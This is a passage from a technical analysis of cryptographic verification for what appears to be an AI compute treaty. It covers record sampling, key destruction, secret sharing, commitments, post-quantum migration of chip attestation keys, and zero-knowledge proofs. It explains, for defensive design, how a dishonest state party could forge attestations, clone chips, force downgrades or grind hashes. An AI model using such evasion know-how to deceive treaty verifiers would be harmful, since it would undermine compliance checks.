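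Sampling loses less, because if the parties keep one record in 100 at random and a violation spans 500 records, the chance that they keep at least one of those 500 is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99.3%. Making the sample random is difficult. A could keep only records whose hashes fall in an agreed range, but Baker and colleagues point out that a prover could then make tiny changes to a record until it had the hash the prover wanted. Avoiding the sample would be easy, because 99 in 100 incriminating records would already fall outside the range, and one small change would normally move the remaining one out. Baker and colleagues prefer to have A submit hashes of all its data first and let B choose among them without seeing the contents.

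When the parties do need a full record, A can keep it and give B only the verdict, so B has no ciphertext to store. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency already work somewhat like this, checking device logs on site while the facility's owner watches. Harack and colleagues propose running the checks in a data centre that both sides have verified. But A's archive could burn down, by accident or on purpose, and a commitment can reveal altered data but can't restore lost data. The treaty would have to treat a missing record as a violation, which is harsh on an honest party that has a fire. The shared data centre is also an attractive target, since a flaw hidden in its hardware could expose many secrets at once.

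Verdicts themselves can reveal too much if B can choose the questions. B could narrow a run's operation count to about a millionth of the possible range by asking twenty times whether the count exceeded a threshold, picking a new threshold each time. The parties should agree on the questions in advance and limit how often B may ask them.

### Encrypting what the other side must hold

If B refuses to leave all the evidence with A, A can encrypt each month's logs under a separate AES-256 key, deposit the ciphertext with B and keep the key in its own vault. A is both the sender and the only intended reader, so it doesn't need public-key encryption, and there is no key exchange for a quantum computer to attack. If B disputes a month, A hands over that month's key. Once the period for disputes ends, A destroys the key, and every copy of the ciphertext becomes useless, including copies that A doesn't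 know about.

Key destruction fails if a backup of the key survives or if someone breaks AES. It also fails if A sent the key to anyone using a public-key scheme, because whoever recorded that message may recover the key long after A has erased it. A could also destroy a key early to hide a violation, or hand over the wrong one. With GCM, a common way of using AES, A could build a single ciphertext that decrypts to one set of logs under one key and a different set under another. A should therefore deposit a commitment to each key along with the ciphertext.

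If B has to read reports as they arrive, both the sender and B need a key. The safest way to deliver it is by hand, for example when inspectors visit the data centre. Using a different 32-byte key for every hourly report from a million chips takes about 280 GB of keys a year, which fits on one small disk. The secrecy of the reports then depends on AES-256 and on the people who carry and store the keys.

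If the parties don't trust even AES to stay secure for 25 years, they can deliver one-time pads to encrypt the reports. At 2,000 bytes per report, a million chips reporting hourly would use 17.5 TB of pad a year, about the capacity of one large hard disk. Network captures are far too large to encrypt this way, but A can usually keep those itself.

People with access to hand-delivered keys can steal or sell them. John Walker, a communications specialist in the US Navy, began selling the Navy's key lists to the Soviet Union in late 1967 and continued, with accomplices he recruited, until his arrest in 1985. The lists let the Soviets read an enormous number of naval messages without breaking the encryption. Destroying used keys promptly limits the damage, because someone who steals keys later can't read the earlier traffic. A chip can do this by starting with a single key and replacing it every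 hour with its hash, erasing the old value, as long as B does the same or archives the decrypted reports under other protection.

Hybrid post-quantum key encapsulation needs no couriers and can replace keys continuously, so it is the practical choice for links that inspectors rarely visit. It protects an archive less well than hand-delivered keys do. Anyone who recorded the session has 25 years to break both of the hybrid's schemes using whatever mathematics and machines appear in that time, and CIRG already expects the new attack on structured lattices to improve. The parties can combine the two methods by hashing a hand-delivered key together with the two encapsulated secrets, so that an eavesdropper would have to steal the delivered key and break both schemes.

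### Splitting a record among several custodians

Secret sharing, which Adi Shamir published in 1979, protects stored data without relying on a problem being hard to compute. Suppose the secret is 5 and any two of three custodians should be able to recover it. The owner picks a line that equals 5 at *x* = 0 and has a random slope, say 11. The shares are the values of 5 + 11*x* at *x* = 1, 2 and 3, keeping only the remainders after division by 17, which are 16, 10 and 4. The first two custodians can subtract 16 from 10 to get the slope, −6, which is equivalent to 11 when only remainders count. They then subtract 11 from 16 to get the secret, 5. The first custodian alone knows only that the line passes through 16 at *x* = 1. Every secret from 0 to 16 fits some line through that point, and all are equally likely, so a faster computer would not help.

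Requiring three shares instead of two adds one random coefficient to the curve, and each further share required adds another. A higher threshold lowers the risk of a leak but raises the risk of losing the record. The figures below assume five custodians, each with an independent 10% chance over 25 years of leaking its share and a 10% chance of losing it.

| Shares needed | Chance that enough shares leak | Chance that too few survive |
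|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 8.1% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.86% | 0.86% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

The assumption that the custodians are independent is optimistic. Three custodian states in one alliance might pool their shares after a change of government, and A would have no way of knowing. Requiring A's share for decryption would prevent this, but A could then block any investigation by losing its share.

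Thieves also have decades to collect shares one at a time. The custodians can counter this by refreshing the shares. In the example, they add 4*x* to the line, which changes the shares to 3, 1 and 16 but leaves the secret at 5. A thief who stole the first custodian's old share (16) and later steals the second one's new share (1) would compute 14 instead of 5. Refreshing fails if a custodian keeps its old shares, and again nobody can check whether it has.

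In secret sharing, each share is as long as the record, so five custodians store five times as much data. The extra storage hardly matters for text. Ten thousand interview transcripts of 60 kilobytes each come to 600 MB, or 3 GB in shares, and these are among the records that most need protection for 25 years or more. For large archives, encrypting the data with AES and splitting only the key takes much less storage, but anyone who holds the ciphertext can then attack AES without needing any shares. The owner also has to deliver the shares by hand or encrypt them with a one-time pad. If the owner sends all five over the internet with ML-KEM, an eavesdropper who records the traffic and later breaks ML-KEM can reconstruct the record.

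### Choosing between hiding and binding

B will hold commitments under almost any of these arrangements. No commitment scheme can be both perfectly hiding and perfectly binding, so the parties have to choose which property to favour.

A *Pedersen commitment*, which Torben Pedersen introduced in 1991, hides perfectly. In a toy version, everyone uses the public numbers 2 and 13 and keeps only remainders after division by 23. To commit to a number *m* from 0 to 10, A picks a random *r* in the same range and publishes

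*C* = 2^*m* × 13^*r*.

When *m* = 3 and *r* = 4, the two factors have remainders 8 and 18, and their product has remainder 6. B learns nothing about *m* from the 6, because every possible *m* has exactly one *r* that gives the same result. For example, *m* = 5 gives 6 when *r* = 10, since the factors then have remainders 9 and 16.

A could therefore open its commitment as 5 instead of 3 if it could find that 10, which is easy for anyone who knows that 2⁷ leaves 13. At realistic sizes, an ordinary computer can't find the exponent linking the two public numbers, but a large enough quantum computer could, because the exponent is a discrete logarithm and Shor's algorithm finds those. As with Dual EC, whoever chooses the public numbers might know the link from the start, so the parties should derive them openly, for instance by hashing an agreed sentence. Once A can find the exponent, its secrets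 remain safe, but it can open any remaining Pedersen commitment to whatever value it likes.

Hash commitments resist the known quantum attacks on binding, but they need random padding to hide predictable contents. Suppose A hashes this record of a training run with no padding: 400 billion parameters, 16,384 chips, start on March 14, 2028, 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations. B knows the format of the record and has a rough idea of A's capacity. It lists 40 plausible model sizes, 50 numbers of chips, the 366 days of 2028 and 270 operation counts (two significant figures over three powers of ten). That makes

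40 × 50 × 366 × 270 ≈ 198 million

possible records. A graphics card that computes a billion hashes a second would try them all in a fifth of a second, and the one that matches is A's record. If A adds 32 random bytes before hashing, B has to guess those too, which multiplies the work by 2²⁵⁶. Even Grover's algorithm would need about 2¹⁴² steps.

Even long contents can be guessable. In November 2026 Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency executive, posted a hash of the title of Anthropic's forthcoming lattice paper so that he could later prove he had known it. The title has 16 words, including "Power-of-Two Cyclotomic Rings". According to Aaronson, Michael DeBono recovered it with the AI models Gemini and Fable, essentially by trying every plausible title. A training configuration follows conventions at least as strict as those for titles, and B would have AI models to help it guess.

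Longer padding can make the hiding almost unconditional. If SHA-384 behaves like a random function, 80 bytes of padding leave practically every possible record consistent with the hash, so B would learn almost nothing even with unlimited computing power. In 1996, Shai Halevi and Silvio Micali gave a slightly more elaborate construction that assumes only that collisions are hard to find. Either method is better for sealed archives than Pedersen commitments, because it hides nearly as well and stays binding against the known quantum attacks. Pedersen commitments do have the advantage that multiplying two of them gives a commitment to the sum of their contents, which is useful in some proofs. If the parties follow Harack and colleagues' advice to use two hash functions in parallel, the padding should be about 128 bytes, since B then has twice as much output to test its guesses against.

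Each record needs its own padding, including records that A combines in a hash tree. To show B that a log belongs to a tree, A reveals the log and the neighbouring hashes on the path to the top, and the nearest of these is the hash of another log. If that second log has no padding of its own, it is as easy to guess as the training run above. The records whose hashes A submits for B's random sampling also need their own padding, because many prompts are short and people ask the same things, which makes the prompts easy to guess.

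## Moving attestation keys on chips already in the field

The parties can change how they encrypt and store records by installing new software. Attestation keys are harder to change because some are burned into chips that are already installed. A treaty that takes effect in 2028 would have to cover accelerators that states bought years earlier, nearly all of which use a classical signature scheme.

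### From the fused secret to the maker's certificate

NVIDIA's H100 is the best-documented AI chip in this respect. Its *confidential computing* mode is meant to hide a customer's work from the machine's owner. NVIDIA publishes little about how the mode works internally. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) pieces it together from patents, talks and experiments with the one open-source component. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2026) extends that account.

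In the factory, NVIDIA burns a secret device identity key into fuses on the chip and signs a certificate for the matching public key. When the chip starts, a small security processor runs code from read-only memory, which checks NVIDIA's signature on the first piece of firmware. The driver on the host computer then supplies firmware for a second processor, which manages the GPU, and the security processor checks that firmware's signatures too. The second processor starts a third, called SEC2. How the chip checks SEC2's firmware isn't public, but Gu and colleagues guess that it uses a public key in hardware or in memory that the factory can write only once.

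The chip also hashes its firmware and settings as it starts. It combines some of these hashes, called *measurements*, with the fused secret to derive an attestation key, so different firmware produces a different key. The device identity key signs a certificate for the attestation key, and the attestation key signs the report and its 64 measurement records.

A verifier follows a chain of five certificates, from the attestation key up to NVIDIA's root. It uses its own copy of the root, because a malicious driver could supply a false one. It then checks with an NVIDIA server whether the company has revoked any of the certificates, and compares the measurements with a signed list of expected values.

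| Part of the chain | Where it is | Can it change? |
|---|---|---|
| Device identity key | fuses | no |
| Start-up code | read-only memory | no |
| GPU management firmware | supplied by the driver | yes, if NVIDIA signs the new version |
| Attestation key | derived inside the chip | changes with the firmware |
| Top three certificates | in the driver | yes |
| Verifier's copy of the root | verifier's computer | yes |

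Network adapters have a similar chain. On the ConnectX-9, according to NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, the first three certificates are part of the device's software image, the factory writes the fourth into protected memory, and the adapter generates the last two each time it starts. Customers can install their own certificate chains in spare slots, so treaty parties could install theirs there. But the separate root-of-trust chips on some NVIDIA boards support only NVIDIA's certificates (NVIDIA, 2025).

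A migration can't change the start-up code, which will always check firmware with the scheme it was built for. If that scheme is classical, an attacker who breaks it can sign malicious firmware that the chip will run. The measurements still help because they are hashes. Malicious firmware would produce a different measurement and a different attestation key, as long as the read-only code measures the firmware before running it. B should compare the measurements with a list that both parties have signed with a post-quantum scheme, because an attacker could also forge NVIDIA's list.

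The fused secret is the other limit. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* describes a private signing key that the factory fuses into the company's newer Blackwell chips. If the fuses hold the elliptic-curve private key itself, anyone who computes that key from the public key also learns the fused value. That would expose any post-quantum key the chip had derived from it, even if ML-DSA was still secure. The new key therefore needs either fresh randomness and protected memory to hold it, or a second fused secret that no classical key reveals. Designers of new chips can avoid the problem by fusing one master secret and deriving every key from it through a hash function, so that breaking one key reveals nothing about the others.

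### The algorithms in use and the hardware on offer

NVIDIA lists ECDSA P-384 with SHA-384 for its network devices and the components of its switch systems. Its open-source verifier for the H100 also uses P-384. The Intel and AMD processors that host the GPUs sign their own reports.

| Maker | Signature on the report | Signatures on the maker's certificates |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA (H100) | ECDSA P-384 | ECDSA P-384 |
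| Intel (SGX, TDX) | ECDSA P-256 | ECDSA P-256 |
| AMD (SEV-SNP) | ECDSA P-384 | RSA-4096 |

A large quantum computer would break all of these. Intel's position may be worse, because the discoveries of December 2026 cast doubt on P-256 and other curves, while the NSA still accepts P-384 as a stopgap. A server's evidence is only as strong as its weaker chain. Intel offers a service that checks the processor's evidence, forwards the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA's service and includes NVIDIA's signed answer in its own, so the combined result depends on both makers' keys.

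Newer parts still have this problem. NVIDIA says that ConnectX-9 adapters and NVLink6 switch chips attest over version 1.1 of SPDM, the standard protocol for querying a device. That version dates from 2020 and has no post-quantum algorithms. Version 1.4, from 2025, adds ML-DSA, SLH-DSA and ML-KEM.

The most complete replacement is Caliptra, an open root-of-trust design that chipmakers can build into their products. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA launched it in 2022. Version 2.0 derives separate P-384 and ML-DSA-87 identity keys from one fused secret. It runs only firmware that carries two valid signatures, one with P-384 and the other with LMS or ML-DSA. Version 2.1 adds ML-KEM. But Caliptra is a block of circuitry, so it can't be added to chips already in the field.

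Another route is the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a standard security chip that stores keys and signs measurements. Version 1.85 of its specification adds ML-DSA and ML-KEM. No TPM chip with post-quantum attestation was on sale early in 2026, according to *Integration of Post-Quantum Cryptography in the Keylime Agent for Quantum-Safe Remote Attestation* (Vaccaro, Bravi and Lioy). Vaccaro and colleagues instead used a software TPM in a protected part of the processor, which isolates keys less well than a separate chip does. By December, wolfSSL was offering a software TPM that supports version 1.85, according to *NSA and NCSC Both Push for Immediate PQC Migration* (Ishikiriyama, 2026).

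Vaccaro and colleagues also measured the overhead of post-quantum attestation by emulating a small Arm board on a laptop and having it sign reports with three schemes.

| Scheme | Time per signed report | Signature | Private key | Time to create the attestation key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECDSA P-256 | 0.28 s | 64 bytes | 32 bytes | 12.7 s |
| RSA-2048 | 0.72 s | 256 bytes | 256 bytes | 16.0 s |
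| ML-DSA-87 | 0.72 s | 4,627 bytes | 4,896 bytes | 11.9 s |

The paper's conclusion that ML-DSA adds no overhead is true compared with RSA, but ML-DSA took 2.6 times as long as ECDSA, which is closer to what AI chips use now. The absolute times come from an emulator, and real chips could be much faster. Even at the emulator's speeds, signing once with ECDSA and once with ML-DSA would take about one second, which hardly matters for an hourly report. The size of the private key could be a bigger problem for a chip with little protected memory. Such a chip can store only the 32-byte seed and rebuild the key from it each time it signs.

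### The migration in order

Suppose the chips can take new firmware and nobody has broken the old scheme yet. The parties can then migrate in seven steps.

1. Both parties list every key and signature that a report depends on, with its algorithm, its location and who can change it. For one server this covers the GPU, the processor, the network adapters, the firmware checks and the signed lists of expected measurements. NVIDIA also puts a factory-made attestation key in a TPM in its switch trays, which is easy to overlook. The list should include key exchanges too, because an H100 and its host derive 44 session keys from a single exchange.

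2. Each chip installs the new firmware and creates a post-quantum key pair. To show that it holds the private key, it uses that key to sign a random number from B.

3. The old key signs an endorsement containing the chip's identity, its measurements, B's random number and a hash of the new public key.

4. Both parties store the endorsement. For a million chips, they can build a hash tree of 20 levels and each sign the top hash with a hash-based root key. After that, neither can add or backdate an entry without the other noticing. At about 10 KB per chip, the full file takes 10 GB.

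5. For an agreed period, perhaps a year, each chip gives its reports a hybrid signature made with the old key and the new one. Faults are likely to appear at this stage, such as a chip that loses its new key after a power cut, and the old key is still there to help with repairs.

6. The parties remove the old root from every verifier and the code for the old scheme from the chips' firmware. Ishikiriyama points out that an attacker can't force software back to an algorithm that its makers left out of it.

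7. From a fixed date, nobody accepts a new report that has only an old signature. B has to go by the time the report arrives, since a forger can write any date into it. The rule also covers any verifier that someone missed in step six.

The old key has to be secure when it signs the endorsement. Suppose a quantum computer breaks P-384 in 2035 and a chip migrates in 2036. A can compute the chip's old private key, create an ML-DSA key pair on a laptop and endorse it in the chip's name. The endorsement is valid, and the laptop can sign B's random number, so B can't tell that the new key isn't in the chip. A can then sign any report it likes with the false key, even after P-384 is replaced, because replacing P-384 doesn't remove that key.

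A might secretly be able to break the old key, so B has reason to check some of the new keys in person. An inspector chooses a chip at random, connects to it directly, sends it a random number and checks the signature against the registry. If A had registered false keys for 1% of its chips, a sample of 459 would include at least one of them with 99% probability. For 0.1%, the sample would have to be ten times as large.

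Some processors can already endorse a new key without new firmware. An AMD attestation report covers the software that the customer loaded, and *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) explains that it also covers data that the customer's software chooses. That data field holds 64 bytes, enough for the hash of an ML-DSA public key. Software inside the protected virtual machine can create a post-quantum key and put its hash in a report that the chip signs with its old key. Unless the software can store the new key safely, the key is lost when the virtual machine shuts down, and the chip has to use the old key to endorse another one. This method helps only while the old key is secure.

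### Publishing the hash of the next key in advance

*Pre-rotation* lets a chip replace its key after the old one is broken. Hardman describes it in a white paper promoting KERI, an open system for managing digital identities. When a chip enrols, it creates two key pairs. The registry records the first public key and only a hash of the second. When the parties want to change keys, the chip reveals the second public key, signs the change with the matching private key and supplies the hash of a third public key. B hashes the revealed key and compares the result with the hash in the registry.

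Chips already in the field can move to a second key if their firmware can create it and the old key signs a hash of the second public key while the parties still trust the old key. A registry records the hash, and the second public key stays on the chip until the change. Someone who later computes the old private key can forge reports but can't take over the chip's identity. Shor's algorithm needs the second public key to compute its private key, and a key that the forger made up wouldn't match the recorded hash. The old key needs to be secure only when the registry records the hash, which could be years before the change. A SHA-384 hash is 48 bytes, so hashes for a million chips take 48 MB.

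KERI relies on a key's rightful owner to notice forgeries and replace the key. Under a treaty, the chip's owner is probably the forger, so B needs the right to demand a new key at any time, and the treaty should count a refusal as a violation. Replacing the key doesn't show which earlier reports were false. The replacement key should already use a post-quantum scheme, because a classical key would be open to attack as soon as the chip revealed it. If the replacement comes from the same fused value as the first key, one break may expose both.

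A chip could also publish two hashes, one of an ML-DSA key and one of an LMS key. If a discovery later weakens the structured lattices that ML-DSA relies on, the parties can switch to the LMS key without trusting anything signed with the ML-DSA key.

### Chips that cannot be updated or have a broken key

The surest solution for a chip that can't take a post-quantum key is to replace it. Baker and colleagues expect that some insecure AI chips may need replacing anyway. Replacing 100,000 accelerators at about $30,000 each would cost about $3 billion, and few owners would agree to pay that to correct a signature.

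A cheaper option is an external signing module, a small security processor next to the chip. The module requests an ordinary report from the chip, checks it and signs it again with ML-DSA. Baker and colleagues note that mutually vetted external devices could be added to existing chips. But once the old signature scheme is broken, the module can't distinguish its own chip from a computer imitating it. If A cut the connection and fed the module false reports, the module would sign them. The evidence would then depend on the enclosure around both devices and on inspectors checking that nobody has opened it. The module can still take its own measurements, such as the chip's power draw or network traffic, and add them to the report.

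If the chip can take new firmware but its old key is already broken, the parties can enrol it again under physical inspection. Inspectors connect the server to their own equipment, disconnect it from every other network and install firmware that both sides have checked. They watch each chip create its new key, then record the public half before reconnecting the server. Without this isolation, a dishonest chip could pass the inspectors' questions to a computer elsewhere. If a server with eight accelerators takes one inspector half an hour, ten inspectors would need 78 working days for 100,000 chips and about three years for a million. Enrolling every chip again is therefore possible, but slow enough to make it a poor emergency plan.

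Inspectors also have to trust how the chip handles the new firmware. If the chip's start-up code accepts forged classical signatures, A could load different firmware after the inspectors leave. The new key would be safe from this only if the chip checked the firmware's measurement and released the key to approved firmware alone.

### How long a supply of one-time keys lasts

If a chip in the field has a hash engine but too little memory for ML-DSA, LMS is an attractive choice. However, each LMS key can produce only a limited number of signatures, and CNSA 2.0 allows only the single-tree form of LMS. The table assumes a chip that computes a million hashes a second and the same settings as the earlier comparison of signature sizes.

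| Tree levels | Signatures | Time to create the key | Lasts at one an hour | Lasts at one a minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 32,768 | 5 minutes | 3.7 years | 23 days |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 2.5 hours | 120 years | 2 years |
| 25 | 33,554,432 | 3.4 days | 3,800 years | 64 years |

A tree of 20 levels is ample for hourly reports but would run out during the life of a chip that signs every minute. At one signature a second, it would last 12 days. The chip has to limit how often it answers, or anyone able to send it requests could use up its key. Factories have the same problem, because a root key with 20 levels that directly certified a million chips would be 95% used up. The root key should instead certify a few intermediate keys, which then certify the chips.

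Running out of one-time keys is at least visible, but using one twice lets others forge signatures. LMS splits the hash of a report into 32 bytes and gives each byte a chain of 256 values, each the hash of the one before. To sign a byte equal to 200, the chip reveals the value 200 steps along the chain. Anyone can hash forward from there but not back, so a forger could only raise a byte. Two more chains sign a checksum that falls when any byte rises, so raising a byte would require going backward on a checksum chain.

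If the chip signs a second report with the same one-time key, a forger can start each chain from the lower of the two revealed points. By a rough calculation, the forger could then sign about one in 2³⁶ randomised versions of a false report, and a graphics card that computes a billion hashes a second could find such a version in a few minutes.

Reuse can happen by accident when an operator restores a backup, copies a key to a second machine or loses power just after signing. To prevent reuse after a power loss, the chip should save the number of the next unused key before it releases a signature. A dishonest owner could also cause reuse deliberately by resetting the memory that holds the number, so the chip needs a counter that only moves forward. One design would use 1,024 fuses, each standing for a block of 1,024 signatures. The chip would blow a fuse when it starts a new block and abandon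 the rest of the block whenever it restarts, which would limit the key to at most 1,024 restarts.

Every LMS signature includes the index of the one-time key that produced it. B can store the last index it saw from each chip and raise an alarm if the next one is not higher.

### Failures that a finished migration can hide

The forged certificate behind the Flame espionage program worked because an old trust anchor was still active. Most issuers had stopped using MD5 by then, but a Microsoft service for licensing remote desktops still signed certificates with it, and those certificates led back to a root that Windows trusted for software. Under a treaty, a forgotten anchor might remain in a backup verifier or in a laptop that inspectors use once a year. Normal traffic won't reveal it, because honest chips no longer send old signatures. The parties should regularly send every verifier a test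 report with only an old signature, and investigate any verifier that accepts it.

In a *downgrade attack*, an attacker makes two devices that support a strong scheme use a weak one. SPDM devices begin by agreeing on algorithms, so an attacker between them could delete ML-DSA from the chip's list and leave only P-384. Signing the negotiation afterwards doesn't help if the signature uses P-384, because the attacker can forge it. On the web, researchers found in 2015 that an attacker could push many browsers and servers back to 512-bit RSA keys, which American export rules had required in the 1990s. The researchers could break such a key within hours for about $100 of rented computing.

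B can resist a downgrade by looking up each chip's scheme in the registry instead of relying on what the chip reports. After step five, a report with only an old signature is a sign of attack or malfunction, and B shouldn't accept it as a fallback. A cluster of such reports from one building would justify an inspection.

Old firmware allows a similar attack. In early versions of AMD's protected virtual machines, each chip signed with one fixed key whatever firmware it was running, so an owner could go back to a version with a known flaw and still produce valid signatures. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) explains that AMD later tied the signing key to the firmware version. This defence fails if someone learns the secret from which the chip derives its keys, and the paper describes recovering that secret on one generation of AMD processors using only software. Anyone who has it can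 sign as a fully updated chip. A post-quantum algorithm would not have prevented this, because the attack recovers the secret without breaking any cryptographic algorithm.

A stolen key also lets its holder clone a chip. If every report includes a counter and the hash of the previous report, B can detect the clone when it and the original both send reports, because two different reports will eventually have the same number or follow the same predecessor. If A turns the original off and lets only the clone report, the sequence shows no such conflict. An inspector can still expose the clone by comparing the real chip's counter with the one in the last report B received.

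## Replacing the proof systems behind private compliance checks

With good keys on its chips, A can show where a report came from. B also wants to check claims about data that A will never show it, such as the weights behind a commitment, which requires zero-knowledge proofs. The most compact proof systems rely on elliptic curves, so the parties will have to replace them as well. How soon depends on whether someone could later forge a proof or extract A's data from a proof that B already holds. With the most widely used systems, a quantum computer would make forgery easy, but nobody could use one to extract A's data from old proofs, provided that A's software made them correctly.

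### Forging a proof with the setup's secret number

Groth16 (2016) and PLONK (2019) are *pairing-based* systems. A pairing is an operation on elliptic-curve points that lets B check a multiplication between numbers it can't see. On the common curve BLS12-381, a Groth16 proof is 192 bytes, and B can check it in a few milliseconds.

Both systems need a setup, in which someone picks a secret number τ, publishes curve points that encode its powers, and destroys τ. Usually many people each contribute to τ, so it stays secret unless all of them cheat. More than 140,000 people contributed to the setup for the Ethereum blockchain, which was completed in 2023.

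PLONK usually stores A's data in *KZG commitments*, which Kate, Zaverucha and Goldberg introduced in 2010. In a toy version that keeps only remainders after division by 17, let τ be 6 and let A's data be the polynomial *p*(*x*) = *x*² + 3. The commitment is *p*(6) = 39, which leaves 5. (A can compute it from the published points without knowing τ.) To show that *p*(2) = 7, A divides *p*(*x*) − 7 by *x* − 2, which gives *x* + 2, and sends the value of that result at τ, which is 8. B checks that

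5 − 7 = (6 − 2) × 8.

Both sides reduce to 15. If *p*(2) were not 7, the division would leave a remainder, so A would have no quotient polynomial to evaluate. In the real scheme, 5, 6 and 8 appear only as curve points, and the pairing does the multiplication.

Suppose A learns that τ is 6 and wants B to believe that *p*(2) = 9. A needs a number *w* for which 5 − 9 = 4*w*. Dividing −4 by 4 gives −1, which is 16 modulo 17. B's check passes because both sides leave a remainder of 13 when divided by 17. PLONK reduces a computation to a handful of such values, so A can choose values that satisfy B's equations and prove any false statement. Someone who knows the secret numbers behind a Groth16 setup can do the same.

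The published points include a base point and τ times that point, so finding τ is a discrete-logarithm problem, which Shor's algorithm solves. The number of people who contributed to τ makes no difference. One calculation would let an attacker forge every later proof that uses the setup, much as breaking a manufacturer's root key exposes all its chips. BLS12-381 has 381-bit coordinates but a 255-bit group order. Scaling the Google estimate for a 256-bit curve suggests that the attack would need about 2.2 times as many gates, or less than an hour on a somewhat larger machine.

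The undisclosed discovery of December 2026 may matter sooner. Valsorda points out that BLS12-381, despite the 381 in its name, has a 255-bit order, which puts it among the short curves he suspects. P-384, the NSA's stopgap, has no practical pairing, so it can't replace BLS12-381.

Removing the secret setup isn't enough to protect a proof system against quantum computers. *NanoZK* (2026) describes a system that proves a language model's output layer by layer without a secret τ, but its commitments still depend on discrete logarithms. A prover with a quantum computer could open them to false values, as with Pedersen commitments.

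### Why old proofs can keep their secrets

Someone who knows the setup's secret numbers can make a valid Groth16 proof of a true statement without having A's data. Such a proof has exactly the same probability distribution as a genuine one, so a genuine proof can't contain any information about the data, and B could never recognise a forgery by examining it.

A Groth16 proof consists of three curve points. A picks two fresh random numbers, which make the first two points uniformly random, and the equation B checks then determines the third. A quantum computer could find the number behind each point, but every set of data that satisfies the statement would fit those numbers equally well. This property is called *perfect* zero knowledge, and no later advance in mathematics can undo it. If the public statement includes a hash of the data, that hash still needs random padding.

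Faulty software can remove this protection. If A's random numbers are predictable, an attacker who can compute discrete logarithms can subtract them from an old proof and test guesses about the data. PLONK needs random terms in its polynomials. In 2024 Marek Sefranek found a gap in how the original design added them, and its designers then closed it. Blockchain software often leaves out this randomness because it uses proofs to save work on public data. A's own engineers should therefore check the prover's randomness before B receives the first proof, since A can't take back a proof that leaks data.

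### How a hash-based proof works

Hash-based systems, often called STARKs, need neither elliptic curves nor a secret setup. Suppose A claims to have started with 3 and doubled it three times, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 17 each time. Its record of the computation is 3, 6, 12, 7.

A first turns the record into a polynomial. It assigns the four values to the points 1, 4, 16 and 13, each of which is four times the one before, and finds the cubic that passes through them:

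*f*(*x*) = 7 + 3*x* + 9*x*² + *x*³.

It then evaluates *f* at the numbers from 1 to 16, puts the results in a hash tree and sends B the top hash. Two different cubics agree at three points at most, so changing one of the original values changes at least 13 of the 16 entries.

Under the doubling rule, *f*(4*x*) − 2*f*(*x*) must be zero at 1, 4 and 16. If it is, dividing it by (*x* − 1)(*x* − 4)(*x* − 16) leaves no remainder, and here the quotient is the constant 11. B picks a few random points outside the original four. A reveals the table entries at those points, along with the neighbouring hashes, and B does the division itself. If A had written 8 instead of 7 at the end of the record, the answer would differ from point to point.

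In a real computation the table has millions of entries and the division gives another large polynomial. B has to test that this polynomial has *low degree*, meaning far fewer coefficients than the table has entries. The usual test, a 2018 protocol called FRI, repeatedly folds the polynomial in half. To fold *f*, A separates the even and odd powers into 7 + 9*y* and 3 + *y*, where *y* = *x*². B sends a random number, say 2, and A adds twice the second part to the first, which gives 13 + 11*y*. If the next random number is 3, the result is 13 + 33 = 46, which leaves 12 after division by 17. Reducing a million coefficients to one takes 20 folds. A commits to each folded table, and B checks at random positions that each table follows from the one before. A table that is far from every low-degree polynomial almost always stays far from one after folding, so a cheater has to break the folding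 rule somewhere, and B's random checks expose it.

A can avoid a live exchange with B by replacing B's random numbers with a hash of everything A has sent so far. This is called the *Fiat-Shamir transform*. A also adds random coefficients to its polynomials and random padding to each entry of the tree, which hides the data almost unconditionally.

These proofs are secure only if nobody can find collisions in the hash function and its output behaves like a random choice. In 2019 Alessandro Chiesa, Peter Manohar and Nicholas Spooner proved that hash-based proofs of this type withstand quantum attackers if the hash function acts like a truly random one. Grover's algorithm still speeds up the search for challenges that would let a false proof pass. At a billion steps a second, forging a proof with 128 bits of security would take about 585 years, but forging one with 100 bits would take only 13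 days. Real quantum computers would be far slower, because every step includes at least one hash.

Many systems use Poseidon, a hash function from 2019, because proofs about it take much less computation than proofs about SHA-384. It has had far less study than SHA-384, and the Ethereum Foundation (2026), a non-profit that funds work on the Ethereum network, was still paying researchers to attack it. A treaty's long-lived commitments should use SHA-384 even where this makes the proofs slower.

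### How many positions B has to check

In B's test, a table counts as false only if it differs from every valid table in more than some fraction δ of its entries. Each random position catches a false table with a probability of about δ. Let ρ be the original length divided by the extended length, which is ¼ in the example. Mathematicians have proved the test secure for δ up to about 1 − √ρ, or ½. Many designers assumed it was also secure for δ almost up to 1 − ρ, or ¾. Each position misses a false table half the time under the proven limit and a quarter of the time under the assumed one, so B needs 128 positions for 128 bits of security instead of the assumed 64.

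The assumption, known as the *proximity-gap conjecture*, is about testing several tables at once. B checks a random combination *f* + *z* · *g* instead of checking *f* and *g* separately. Roughly, a gap exists if, whenever many of these combinations are close to valid tables, *f* and *g* are both close too (Ben-Sasson, Carmon and colleagues, 2025, *On Proximity Gaps for Reed–Solomon Codes*). Without a gap, two false tables could combine into one that looks valid.

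Three groups disproved the strongest form of the conjecture within a week in November 2025. Crites and Stewart (2025), in *On Reed–Solomon Proximity Gaps Conjectures*, refuted the versions behind FRI and several newer tests, including WHIR. Krachun, Kazanin and Haböck (2026), in *Failure of proximity gaps close to capacity*, later gave a simple counterexample for a type of table that provers commonly use. These results concern values of δ close to 1 − ρ, and the conjecture is still open for most of the range between the two limits. Mohnblatt (2025), in *Proximity Gaps*, estimates that choosing δ just outside the refuted region makes proofs 2% to 3% larger. Lowering δ to the proven limit roughly doubles proof size and verification time, but hardly changes proving time.

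Some deployed systems lost much of their security margin. Kadianakis (2025), in *Shipping an L1 zkEVM #2*, warns that a system advertised as having 100 bits of security might have only 80. At the Bitcoin network's rate of roughly 10²¹ hashes a second, 2⁸⁰ tries would take about 20 minutes, 2¹⁰⁰ about 40 years, and 2¹²⁸ about ten billion years.

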